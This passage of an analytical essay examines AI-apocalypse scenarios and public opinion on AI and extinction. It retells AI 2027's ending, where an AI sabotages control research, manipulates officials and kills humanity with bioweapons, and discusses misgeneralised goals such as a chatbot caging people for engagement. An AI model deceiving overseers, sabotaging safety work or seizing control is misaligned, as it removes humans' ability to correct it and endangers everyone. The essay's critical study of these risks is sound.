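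The economist Brian Albrecht attacked the Citrini essay's reasoning in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Economic Forces, 2026), and several of his points also apply to L Rudolf L's story. He argues that all output circulates, because gross domestic product is an accounting identity in which every dollar of output is a dollar of somebody's income. If workers earn less, owners earn more, which they either spend or save, and savings pay for investment. The essay's scenario requires consumer spending to collapse while investment booms, and Albrecht thinks the economy as a whole can't then be called stagnant.

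This is a good reply to the Citrini essay, which predicts a slump, but a much weaker one to L Rudolf L, whose planet has no slump. The trucks in the toy economy are investment, and somebody owns the income from them. That owner may well be the last inhabitant, whose fortune satisfies the accounting identity. The identity guarantees only that someone owns the output on paper, so it can hold even if the owner has nothing to eat.

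Albrecht also quotes a fellow critic, Steinberg, who says that investing in AI makes sense only if somebody has the income to buy what it produces. This is right for human investors, since people build factories to have something to consume eventually. A program whose only goal is a rising profit figure doesn't need an eventual consumer. So whether the planet makes economic sense depends on whether a person or such a program is deciding to invest.

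Albrecht's argument about jobs relies on comparative advantage. Suppose AI is a hundred times better than people at writing software and ten times better at caring for patients. To provide the care a person could give in an hour, the AI gives up software that would take a person ten hours to write. A person who provides the same care gives up only one hour of coding, so people have a comparative advantage in care even though the AI is better at both jobs. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall. The theory shows that people will have something to sell, but not that they will earn enough to live on. He leaves the awkward example of horses, which lost their jobs to engines, for another post.

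Restrepo (2025), a paper by a Yale economist, models an economy where computing power can do all valuable work. Wages move towards the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a person's labour. Labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero, and growth comes from adding more computers. Wages needn't fall as that share shrinks. In the toy economy, for example, people still consume 60 units after 20 years. But if computing power becomes very cheap and food doesn't, a wage tied to the price of computing won't buy much food.

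### Why companies might lay off their own customers

Within days of Albrecht's post, *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gave the fear of lost customers a firmer basis. It argues that companies would automate their way to ruin even if they could all see it coming, because each company keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but bears only part of the resulting loss in sales.

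The paper's illustrative figures correspond to a worker who earns 100 and whom AI can replace for 30, which saves the company 70. The worker recovers 30 of the lost wages from a new job or benefits, so their income falls by 70. Because they spent half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses 35 in sales. If ten companies share the market equally, the one that dismissed the worker loses only 3.5 of this, and its competitors lose the other 31.5.

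In the model, each further task is harder to automate than the one before. Let *s* be the saving per worker, *ℓ* the lost sales, *N* the number of companies and *k* the rate at which automation gets harder. A company acting alone automates a fraction (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its work, whereas companies that agreed on a common policy would choose (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. With ten companies, the figures above give 66.5/*k* and 35/*k*, so each company automates 1.9 times as much as would be best for all of them. A monopoly would choose the lower level, because it would bear the whole loss itself. With very many companies, the ratio rises to two. The formulas then imply that owners make no more profit than if nobody had automated, provided that some people are still employed to do the harder tasks.

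Foresight doesn't stop companies from automating, because automating is the best choice for each company whatever the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income would improve people's lives without changing this incentive. In their model, the remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the sales other companies lose when that task is automated, which is 31.5 in the example.

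The basic version of the model exaggerates the loss by assuming that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, but the trap remains in versions that relax this assumption. More importantly, these companies still need human customers, unlike the economy on L Rudolf L's planet. Their owners suffer from the layoffs and would gain from a well-designed tax, so they have a selfish reason to support one. Owners of companies in a production web lose that reason because their companies have found other customers. As it becomes easier for machines to sell to one another, a crash becomes less likely, but the pressure to look after people also weakens.

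### How a rich person could starve

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the loss of wages wouldn't disempower everyone, because people would still own the machines. All income would go to the human owners of capital unless AI systems earned wages, which governments could tax. Owners would also decide which goods and culture to pay for, and the leaders of a few powerful states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them of any danger. The likely result would be extreme inequality, with a few people in control and most powerless.

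Owners could lose control if their AI were *misaligned*, meaning that its goals differed from those its makers intended. According to the response, this is possible, but a world in which AI is properly aligned and all people lose power anyway is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe due to misalignment. A reader of Critch's essay similarly asked at what point a company that truly served its shareholders would start acting against them.

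The most serious objection to the story's ending is that the rich could still afford food. The starvation of the poor on that planet is easy to explain. If the price of land rises as fast as output in the toy economy, a field costs 45 times as much after 20 years, and a family on an unchanged income can't compete with a data centre for it. But a shareholder whose income has also risen 45-fold can. A company that maximises profit should be willing to sell food to that shareholder, and if nobody else is farming, it can set the price.

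The last inhabitant can therefore starve only if the fortune is unusable. The companies might trade in a currency that people can't spend, as they do in one of Critch's versions. Advisers might falsely report that they have carried out the owner's wishes, which Christiano expects to happen to investors. Or the soil and water might already be gone. When a reader asked why shareholders hadn't sold in time, L Rudolf L replied that selling wouldn't have helped, because somebody else would have bought the shares and the companies would have carried on. That doesn't explain why shareholders couldn't give the companies orders while they still owned them.

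The sceptical response constructs its own scenario in which everyone loses power without the machines seeking it. About twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete. People who let their AI systems pursue some pointless aims of their own get ahead of people who don't, and they come to believe that this is harmless or even right. Careful owners keep their money for a while but control a smaller share every year. The author found this scenario more convincing than expected, though still less likely than the alternatives.

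Even here, one rich owner could afford to support everyone. In the toy economy, keeping the whole population at its old standard of living costs 60 units a year. After 20 years, an owner who really controlled 2 per cent of output would have about 90 units a year, enough to support everybody and still be rich. Everyone can starve only if no such owner is left, or if none of them cares enough to help.

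## Human-like creatures bred to approve

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the darker of its two endings, AI has ended poverty and cured most diseases by 2029, and people who have lost their jobs to it live on a luxurious universal basic income, but it kills them in mid-2030.

An arms race leads to this ending. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, notices signs that its model Agent-4 is sabotaging research on controlling AI. A committee of executives and officials could slow the project down, but they continue because a Chinese company is only months behind. Agent-4 then builds a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 has no need to rebel because it gives better advice than anyone else and officials nearly always take it. In 2029, the United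 States and China agree to replace their rival AIs with a joint system, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want everybody to flourish. But the two AIs that design it are misaligned, so it serves their goals instead.

By early 2030, robot factories have filled their special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, then decides that they are too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. AI 2027 adds in a footnote, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died." Whether or not a running copy would count as a living person, these copies are not running, and five years later they are still in a memory bank.

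By then, data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth, and their research is going extremely well. Bioengineered human-like creatures sit all day in something like offices, look at readouts of the work and excitedly approve of everything. They are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". Just as breeders kept only the wolf traits they liked, these creatures have an office worker's enthusiasm without the ability to object.

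The creatures are flesh and blood and probably feel something, so this isn't strictly a lifeless utopia. They even seem to be enjoying themselves. A reader who finds the scene horrible therefore needs a reason other than that nobody is there to benefit.

### How a machine could come to want approval

The scenario's only explanation for the creatures is that they satisfy some of Agent-4's drives. A footnote sums up Agent-4's goals as doing impressive research, gaining knowledge and resources, and increasing its power, but doesn't mention approval. However, *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, describes a process that could produce a drive for approval.

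OpenBrain writes a document called the Spec, in which it might tell its AI to be helpful, harmless and honest. Training can't reward honesty directly, so it rewards answers that scorers approve of, using approval as a proxy for honesty. The scorers are sometimes people and more often other AI systems, and they can mistake a convincing answer for an honest one.

An AI trained in this way may end up wanting something that merely went along with high scores during training, rather than the scores themselves. In an experiment that Kokotajlo describes, researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in small virtual mazes, and always put the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it toward the corner. During training, going to the corner first had earned the same scores as going to the cheese, and was easier to learn. Kokotajlo imagines that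 an AI trained partly on video games might similarly come to like seeing numbers rise, and neglect its work if somebody added a score counter to the office chat program.

Lifland described the later steps in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). At first the models flatter people, because training has rewarded answers that sound good. Then they develop drives of their own, which the company notices but only partly trains away. Agent-4 is clever enough to reflect on these drives and try to reconcile them. It settles on pursuing things useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and power. A liking for approval could easily survive this process.

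While Agent-4 depends on people, it has to earn their approval with work that is good, or at least looks good. Once it can design living things, it can get more approval with less trouble by making creatures that like everything. People get tired, find fault and take up land that could hold solar panels.

By that reasoning, though, the creatures are wasteful. They need food, air and desks, while a program could print "well done" a million times a second without any of these. The scene makes sense only if Agent-4's drive is so specific that nothing but excited, human-looking staff will satisfy it.

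### Mink and its chat partners

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can know in advance how specific such a drive will be. In a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander retold their example of Mink, a chatbot that a company trains to keep users chatting. In the first version, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider far too simple, Mink becomes superintelligent and locks people in cages, where it makes them chat day and night and express constant delight.

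In a more complicated version of the story, Mink prefers synthetic partners to real ones, so it kills everybody and talks to AI systems it has built to be perfectly engaged. In another, certain strings of nonsense set off its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation, so it spends eternity receiving them. In the last, it likes angry partners better than happy ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares base this on human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and so gave humans appetites for things like sex, food and status. Those appetites now lead some people to use contraception, join monasteries or take fentanyl. Someone who knew only what evolution selected for could not have predicted these behaviours.

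The approving creatures in *AI 2027* fall somewhere between Mink's caged humans and its synthetic partners, and Agent-4 could as easily have stopped at another point on that scale. Just as wolves weren't already the ideal pets when people began breeding them into dogs, ordinary people are unlikely to be the ideal source of approval for a machine that wants something like human praise. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they were, so the machine probably wouldn't be content with them.

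Preferring something else to people doesn't by itself give a machine a reason to kill them. The book's fifth chapter considers several forms of the hope that AI would spare us. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, lists why AI wouldn't leave us alone in such a big universe among the questions answered there. Lifland is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares that AI wouldn't leave us alone. He puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50 per cent, and recalls that many of his co-authors were close to 50 per cent when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive, perhaps in Antarctica, would slow the machines' building only slightly, so an AI that cared about us even a tiny amount might do it.

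### The evidence for such drives

A toy network that prefers a corner is very different from a superintelligence that wants approval. Kokotajlo himself raises the main difficulty, which is that the goals the developers intended would also have earned high scores in training, so an AI might learn those instead. Which goal it learns depends on which is easiest for that kind of network to pick up, and he calls predicting this more an art than a science, "if even that".

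The supplement gives the three main authors' guesses about which kinds of goals would be prominent in Agent-3, the model before Agent-4. For proxies and generally useful goals such as power, Kokotajlo and Lifland each said 50 per cent and Larsen said 80. For the goals that the developers intended, Kokotajlo said 15 per cent, Larsen 30 and Lifland 40. The figures can total more than 100 because an AI may have several goals at once. So even the people who wrote the race ending thought there was a fair chance that the AI would partly adopt the goals its developers intended.

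Lifland told AXRP that the team worked out the AI's goals in whiteboard sessions, and he recalled giving the outcome they chose a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. When the interviewer asked how they had decided that the AI would be misaligned at all, he said it was probably the team's median view from the start, and that such views are hard to change.

The best defense of *AI 2027* is that the company in its story, OpenBrain, doesn't know what goals its AI has either. As *AI 2027* points out, OpenBrain can write down the goals it wants and train for them, but it can't look inside the model to check whether the training worked. It can only watch how the model behaves and hope that this continues. That is a good reason to worry about AI having some unintended goal, but not a reason to think that the goal would be approval in particular.

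### Losing one part of what people value

Yudkowsky had explained years earlier why a cheerful planet might still be a disaster. In his blog essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claimed that any future not shaped by values inherited in detail from human ones "will contain almost nothing of worth". He said he would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, but he thought such a galaxy would come about only if somebody who valued that kind of variety worked to create it.

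Yudkowsky described three minds that each lack one thing. The first shares nearly all our values except our dislike of repetition, so it finds the single best experience and replays it forever. The second wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but has done neither. The third cares about everything except experience, and makes genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. This third case is Bostrom's uninhabited society again, and Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't quite know whether it was possible.

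The creatures in *AI 2027* probably have experiences, so they avoid the third mind's problem. They also partly avoid the second's, because the research they cheer for is real, although they would presumably cheer just as much if it failed. But they lack novelty and any chance to learn, discover or choose. Few parents would want their child to spend a whole life on such work, even if an afternoon of it might be pleasant.

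Agent-4 complicates this judgment. If it is conscious, the planet still has someone who makes discoveries and may enjoy them. Kokotajlo suggests that training could give an AI something like curiosity, because learning is often useful, and even something like boredom, because repetitive situations are often traps. Yudkowsky had argued that most powerful minds would explore only as much as was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found. A planet of busy laboratories is much more interesting than the universe tiled with paperclips that he expected. Someone who would accept machines as humanity's heirs might accept Agent-4, though the way it came to replace humanity would count heavily against it.

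### Sudden collapse or gradual loss

Many readers will doubt that losing one valuable feature could ruin a whole future. Whether it could depends on how the features combine. Suppose a future has five such features, each scored from 0 to 1, and it scores 0 on one and 1 on the rest. Its value is 0.8 if we average the scores, but 0 if we multiply them.

The other values do seem to depend on consciousness, since friendship and enjoyment are worth little or nothing to beings that feel nothing. Novelty seems to add value without the others depending on it. A creature that relives the same good day forever still gets a good day each time, and someone who thinks that happiness is all that matters would rate its world very highly. Yudkowsky claimed only that some losses would be fatal, and his case is strong for consciousness but much weaker for novelty.

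Value can also decline gradually when the features are multiplied together. If all five fall to 90 per cent, the product is still 59 per cent. Value collapses only if one of them falls almost to zero, and a powerful machine might push it there. If the machine gives a feature no weight, it will sacrifice all of it for the smallest gain towards its goals, much as Consensus-1 gives up humanity for more building land. That can happen only if nobody who values the feature is strong enough to prevent it. Consensus-1 has no rival, so a collapse is easier to believe in this story than in a world where several AIs with different goals had to bargain.

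### A story offered as a forecast

Lem could turn the Indiots into discs without having to be realistic, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors set out to write a scenario they believed was realistic. Readers can therefore fairly ask how likely each part of it is, and some parts are much better supported than others.

Lifland roughly remembered one calculation of how fast AI would progress. An AI that could do all of a company's programming would make research five times as fast. People working alone would need about three years to get from that AI to one that outdid the best researchers, so with the AI it would take about three-fifths of a year. In a newer model, a tenfold improvement in the efficiency of AI software multiplies research effort by 10<sup>*M*</sup>, and the next tenfold improvement requires 10<sup>*β*</sup> times as much accumulated research. If *M* is greater than *β*, each tenfold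 improvement comes faster than the last.

Lifland has no comparable model of what an AI will want. He has tried a very simple one, but says it would need a way to work out which goals a given kind of training produces, and nobody has that. The approving creatures come from the part of the scenario about what the AI wants. If there is a 15 per cent chance of the goals that the team chose, and a 50 per cent chance that the AI then kills everybody, the chance of both is about 7.5 per cent if they are independent, even if an AI takeover were certain. That figure does not account for the chance that the AI would also create the creatures in offices.

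A vivid scene makes such odds easy to forget. Lifland says the team chose to write a story partly because it feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future lists *AI 2027*, along with Critch's essay on automated companies, among "analyses by AI researchers" that make clear how AI could lead to extinction. A coherent story can help show that something is possible, but not that it is likely. Alexander, who rewrote the final draft to make it more engaging, puts the probability of an AI catastrophe below 25 per cent.

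Lifland defends specific forecasts as riskier than vague ones but more useful, because they give critics something to disagree with. He also thinks a story containing only the likeliest events would be too tame. If an extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in the five years from mid-2025 to mid-2030 is about 84 per cent. That justifies including some extraordinary events, though it doesn't make the particular ones in the story any likelier.

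The team wrote the second ending partly to show readers that they weren't certain of doom. In it, the committee votes six to four to slow down, OpenBrain switches to models whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives. Lifland says the team tried for a long time to write a happy ending that depended less on luck but couldn't find one that seemed realistic.

The scenario was already becoming outdated when it came out. Kokotajlo's median forecast was close to the story's timeline when they started writing, but had moved later by the time they published. In August 2026, Lifland also thought they had been wrong to put one company clearly ahead. OpenAI seemed to be leading when they began in early 2024. Its rivals were catching up before publication, but changing the story to reflect this would have meant reworking the whole plot. He now expects a close race, and thinks they could have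 foreseen it if they had guessed that computing power would be spread among several companies. In such a race, rival AIs might keep one another in check or, if they were all misaligned, cooperate against people.

Events can show that the story's timeline or number of companies was wrong, but they would give much less evidence about its ending until it arrived. Consensus-1 waits until it is sure of winning, and in the meantime diseases disappear, the Dow Jones passes one million and people trust the machines more every week. Someone living through 2029 in the story would see much the same good news whether the AI meant to look after humanity or to replace it with human-like creatures bred to approve of the AI.

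## What surveys and experiments show about these fears

A story can express what people fear even if it is a poor forecast, as *AI 2027* may turn out to be. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works about AI and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope for much longer lives (immortality), but could lose their identity as they become more machine than human (inhumanity). They hope for a life without work (ease), but could become redundant (obsolescence). They hope that machines will satisfy their desires (gratification), but could end up preferring machines to each other (alienation). They hope for power over their enemies (dominance), but their own weapons could turn on them (uprising). In this scheme, whether a hope turns into its fear depends largely on whether people keep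 control of the machines.

The lifeless utopia isn't one of the eight categories, but it comes closest to an extreme form of obsolescence, as in "A Disneyland Without Children", where people lose their jobs and then their usefulness as customers. *R.U.R.* belongs under uprising. Capaldi's plan to replace Josie in *Klara and the Sun* fits best under inhumanity, because the worry is whether anything of her would survive. Bostrom's uninhabited society is harder to place because all four fears concern something that happens to people, and a planet of machines that feel nothing would be just as empty if people had never existed.

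### Eight sentences about the future

Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan of the BBC then tested the scheme on the British public. For *Scary Robots* (2019), they surveyed 1,078 members of an online market research panel and weighted the answers to match the UK population. The 85 per cent who had heard of AI read one sentence about each hope and fear, in random order. For gratification, they read that AI might become "the perfect friend", and for obsolescence, that it might "replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising".

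Respondents rated each sentence from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and rated how likely it was to come true on a similar scale. The table counts ratings of 8 to 10 as excited or likely and ratings of 1 to 3 as concerned, so it leaves out ratings of 4 to 7.

| Hope or fear | Excited | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | 11% | 30% | 18% |
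| Alienation | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Dominance | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Obsolescence and alienation worried slightly more people than an uprising did, so films about killer robots don't seem to have kept people from worrying about less dramatic outcomes. The researchers had presented the idea of AI as a perfect friend as a hope, but even that worried nearly three times as many people as it excited.

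Cave and colleagues acknowledge that they mistakenly mentioned relationships and socialising in the sentence for obsolescence, when these belonged under alienation. The two figures of 51 per cent may therefore partly measure the same worry. None of the eight sentences described a world without people, and the fear of relying too much on machines assumes that people still exist.

### Work and meaning since 2025

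The British survey predates the chatbots that many people now think of when they hear about AI, and a quarter of the respondents who described AI in their own words mentioned robots. Later, the third wave of the UK government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found that people understood AI better than before, but a growing proportion expected it to harm society overall, and "scary" was still a common word for it.

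Jobs are the main worry. In a King's College London survey that Euronews (2026) reported on in May, four in ten respondents thought AI had more disadvantages than advantages. According to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*, half the public expected job losses from AI to do more economic damage than a normal recession, because AI would keep improving and displace workers again before they could recover. One in five people, and one in three university students, thought the losses would come fast enough to cause civil unrest.

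These answers resemble the early headlines in "A Disneyland Without Children", which also begin with office work, but not its ending, where the economy carries on after everyone has starved. People who expect riots assume that many people will still be alive, and the figures give no evidence that they imagine an economy without people.

An American survey dealt more directly with the fear of losing a purpose. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Public opinion on being human in 2035 topline* (2025) reports the answers 1,005 US adults gave in July 2025. Asked how AI would affect people's identity, meaning and purpose by 2035, 42 per cent expected more negative change than positive and 9 per cent the reverse. For social and emotional intelligence, the figures were 55 and 9 per cent. Respondents were least pessimistic about curiosity, which Campbell thought humanity could not survive losing,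 with 38 per cent expecting more negative change and 24 per cent more positive.

The same people sounded less worried when the question was more general. Asked whether AI would change the essence of being human for better or worse, the largest group, 41 per cent, expected about as much good as harm, and 25 per cent expected mostly harm. Listing specific abilities that people might lose probably makes them think of more losses. The researchers add in the centre's summary that people with more education were more likely to expect harm, which is unusual for a new technology and makes it hard to dismiss the worry as ignorance.

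### Support for a ban on sentient AI

Most Americans seem not to want machines that can feel. Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, analysed surveys from 2021 and 2023. About one in five US adults thought that some AI was already sentient, and 69 per cent supported a ban on developing sentient AI. People who feared an unconscious civilisation in particular might instead want some machines to be able to feel.

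There are reasons to be careful with this apparent large majority for Hoel's plan to keep machines from becoming humanity's conscious heirs. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which draws on the same research programme, reports that 71 per cent supported regulation to slow AI down, but 37 per cent opposed it when asked about opposition instead. The figures total more than 100 per cent, so some people apparently agree with whichever statement they read.

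Respondents disliked other unfamiliar technologies about as much. In the same results, 71 per cent wanted to ban AI-enhanced humans, 72 per cent wanted to ban hybrids of robots and humans, and 59 per cent opposed copying human minds into computers. Support for banning sentient AI may therefore express a general wish to leave things as they are. The question was also about a world that still has people in it. Someone could today oppose building machines that suffer and still hope that, if machines outlive us, they will be able to enjoy something.

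### How bad extinction would be

Experiments can get closer to the intuitions behind the stories because researchers can change one part of a scenario at a time. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

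Someone who thinks mainly about the victims will say that losing the first 80 per cent of humanity makes the greater difference, because it includes most of the deaths. Someone who thinks mainly about the future will say that losing the last 20 per cent does, because it leaves no survivors to rebuild. The researchers describe the second view as finding extinction *uniquely bad*.

Different participants read different versions. One replaced the people with zebras, and another made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider that humanity could have a long future unless everybody died. In the utopian version, humanity would go on for a very long time without war, crime or sadness as long as somebody survived, even if 80 per cent of the population was lost. The table shows how many of the 1,251 British and 855 American participants found extinction uniquely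 bad.

| Version | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% |

The percentages leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order. Counting those people lowers the British figures to 19 per cent for the plain version and 67 per cent for the utopian one, which is still a very large difference. Oxford students showed the same pattern, with 37 per cent finding extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 77 per cent in the utopian one. Of the 28 people who named reducing the risk of extinction as their most important cause, 24 found extinction uniquely bad even in the plain version.

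Most people, then, don't think of the lost future unprompted, but many care about it once somebody describes it. The utopian version probably exaggerates this effect. In it, humanity recovers to its original size after the smaller catastrophe, whereas the plain version leaves out what happens to the survivors. The recovery makes that catastrophe look less terrible, so some participants may have changed their answer without coming to see extinction as any worse.

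The version about sterility is the closest to *After World*, where a virus leaves people unable to have children. That version doubled the British figure. The American figure rose less, from 19 to 29 per cent, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

None of the versions described a utopia without people. The wonderful future that participants didn't want to lose had happy people in it, and when everybody died, human knowledge and culture disappeared too. So we don't know what participants would have said if everybody had died but machines had preserved that knowledge and culture and continued scientific research.

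### Why people think extinction is bad

A newer study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), also asked people for their reasons. In two small online samples of Americans, 66 to 69 per cent thought extinction within a century would be bad. About a quarter thought it would be neither good nor bad, and nearly 7 per cent thought it would be good, so writers of these stories can't assume that every reader will mind the absence of people.

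Participants agreed most strongly with three reasons why extinction would be bad: it would destroy all human progress, break a duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to the people who died. Machines that carried on human science, like the curious machine Kenlin wants in "Twilight", might partly ease the worry about progress. They would ease the worry about future generations only for people who accepted the machines as the next generation. Pain matters less in stories where people dwindle peacefully, although participants tended to think that even a painless extinction would be bad.

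How much people care is harder to measure. When Coleman and colleagues asked whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, 63 per cent of one American sample agreed. Another American sample ranked it sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People can sincerely dread the end of humanity and still want the government to deal with problems like healthcare first.

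### Choosing a happy illusion

Other stories keep people, or something like them, in a pleasant state that is partly false. Morel's guests repeat a happy week forever, and the planners in *After World* promise everyone a virtual home. In the 1970s, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would choose such a life. In his thought experiment, a machine could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and they would forget that none of it was real. If a good life depended only on experiences, connecting to the machine would be the obvious choice.

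Most people say they would refuse to plug into an experience machine, a hypothetical device that simulates a life of pleasant experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent refused in one study and 71 per cent in another. For decades, philosophers took such reactions as nearly decisive evidence that people value reality for its own sake.

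Felipe De Brigard suspected that people might want to keep the life they had, so he reversed the question. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education described it, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mistake, tells you that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want him to unplug you. Someone who values reality above everything else should say yes.

When the real life outside was a bad one, only 3 of 24 students chose to leave the machine. In a fairer version, De Brigard told participants only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59 per cent still preferred to stay. This suggests *status quo bias*, an inappropriate preference for things to remain the same. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that risk aversion may also influence the choice.

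His samples were small, however. The philosopher Basil Smith also pointed out that leaving the machine would mean losing everyone you had ever loved, or at least the people you took them to be, and that staying for their sake isn't a bias. When Smith tried a similar scenario on a more varied group in two countries, 71 per cent chose to stay, but he had put extra emphasis on having to start life again.

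Dan Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias was the best explanation for refusing Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he then tried to remove the distractions one at a time, giving each student in four first-year classes in New Zealand one of seven scenarios. With Nozick's own scenario, 66 of 79 students (84 per cent) chose reality. Removing irrelevant details lowered the share by 16 percentage points, and asking students what a stranger should do, rather than what they would choose themselves, lowered it by another 12. In the last version, the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine without knowing it, so neither choice would preserve the life he was used to. The share fell by another 12 points, to about 44 per cent.

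The students were almost evenly divided, and Weijers concluded that his improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter. His figures also suggest that status quo bias explains only part of the 40-point difference, since removing it directly accounted for 12 points. Choosing for a stranger may also have reduced the bias, because Boris's habits aren't the student's own.

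Fiction can also affect how people respond to Nozick's experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that they may be thinking of *The Matrix* (1999), a film in which machines keep people in a simulation after defeating them in a war. A viewer who objects to that simulation may be objecting to slavery. In Nozick's later version of the thought experiment, friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machine, and nobody has to use it.

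These experiments weaken one objection to the creatures in *AI 2027*, that their happiness isn't a response to anything they have achieved, because many people might accept such happiness if they already had it. They don't weaken the objection to an uninhabited planet. Everyone who connects to Nozick's machine still feels something, so being willing to connect is no reason to welcome a world where nobody feels anything.

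### A question still to be asked

No published study seems to have asked people directly to judge a flourishing world of machines with no people in it. The closest is a question in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, for which Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,099 US adults. They asked which universe was better, and one of the possible answers was "one without humans". They adapted the question from a tweet and didn't say what such a universe would contain, so someone who chose that answer might have been imagining a forest, a city of robots or bare rock.

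*World Making for a Future with Sentient AI* analyses what 2,401 Americans expected of a world in which sentient AI is widespread. Respondents had mixed expectations about whether people would exploit the machines, treat them cruelly or campaign for their rights, all scenarios in which people still exist.

A direct test would have to separate several things that the stories mix together. Participants would need to know whether the machines were conscious, or their answers would depend on what each person assumed. They would also need to know why the people were gone, because they might object to a massacre rather than to the world that followed it. Status quo bias would be a problem too, since everyone who takes a survey lives in a world with people. Researchers could reduce it by describing a lifeless planet and asking whether it would be better to settle it with people or with equally contented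 machines.

### Can fears be read from fiction?

The stories themselves are not a reliable substitute for such a study, because writers choose plots that hold a reader's attention. The anthropologist Beth Singler says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that "dystopia can be fun", and L Rudolf L found a slow economic catastrophe hard to dramatise. A fear that is common in fiction may therefore be less widespread than one that rarely appears because it makes a dull story.

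Singler also says that most stories about AI are written for and by young white men, which may affect who knows the stories. In the British survey, 48 per cent of men but only 39 per cent of women had heard the idea that computers might become more powerful than us. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* gives a gendered reading of Cave and Dihal's eight categories, and its title refers to a 1938 story about a robot wife. A reader who identifies with the robot may see a hope such as gratification differently.

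Fiction might also cause the fears it seems to express. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* lists science fiction and mass media among four influences on public opinion, but it proposes this explanation without testing it. The evidence is mixed. When 622 people in the British survey described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction, and six of those named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. But people don't always know where their ideas come from, so fiction may have influenced many more.

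Pauketat and colleagues found that people who identified more strongly as science fiction fans trusted AI more and felt more positive about it. People who agreed that reality matches science fiction saw slightly more risk but also had more trust. These results count against the simple claim that the stories have scared the public, because if they mainly frightened people, fans should be the most frightened. The stories may still have some influence, since people who already like technology may be more likely to become fans.

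The classification and most of the surveys also come from the English-speaking world. Cave and colleagues say their eight categories summarize Anglophone Western stories, and note that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about having AI as a friend. Čapek, Lem and Bioy Casares wrote in Czech, Polish and Spanish, so stories of an empty world aren't unique to English, but three European and Latin American writers can't represent the rest of the world.

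Cave and Dihal later edited *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of essays on how different cultures picture intelligent machines. In one essay, Bing Song draws on Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought to explain why people in China have panicked less about machines overtaking humans. She argues that these traditions separate humans less sharply from the rest of nature and treat change as normal. A reader brought up on such ideas might find the last scene of "Twilight" sad but not outrageous.

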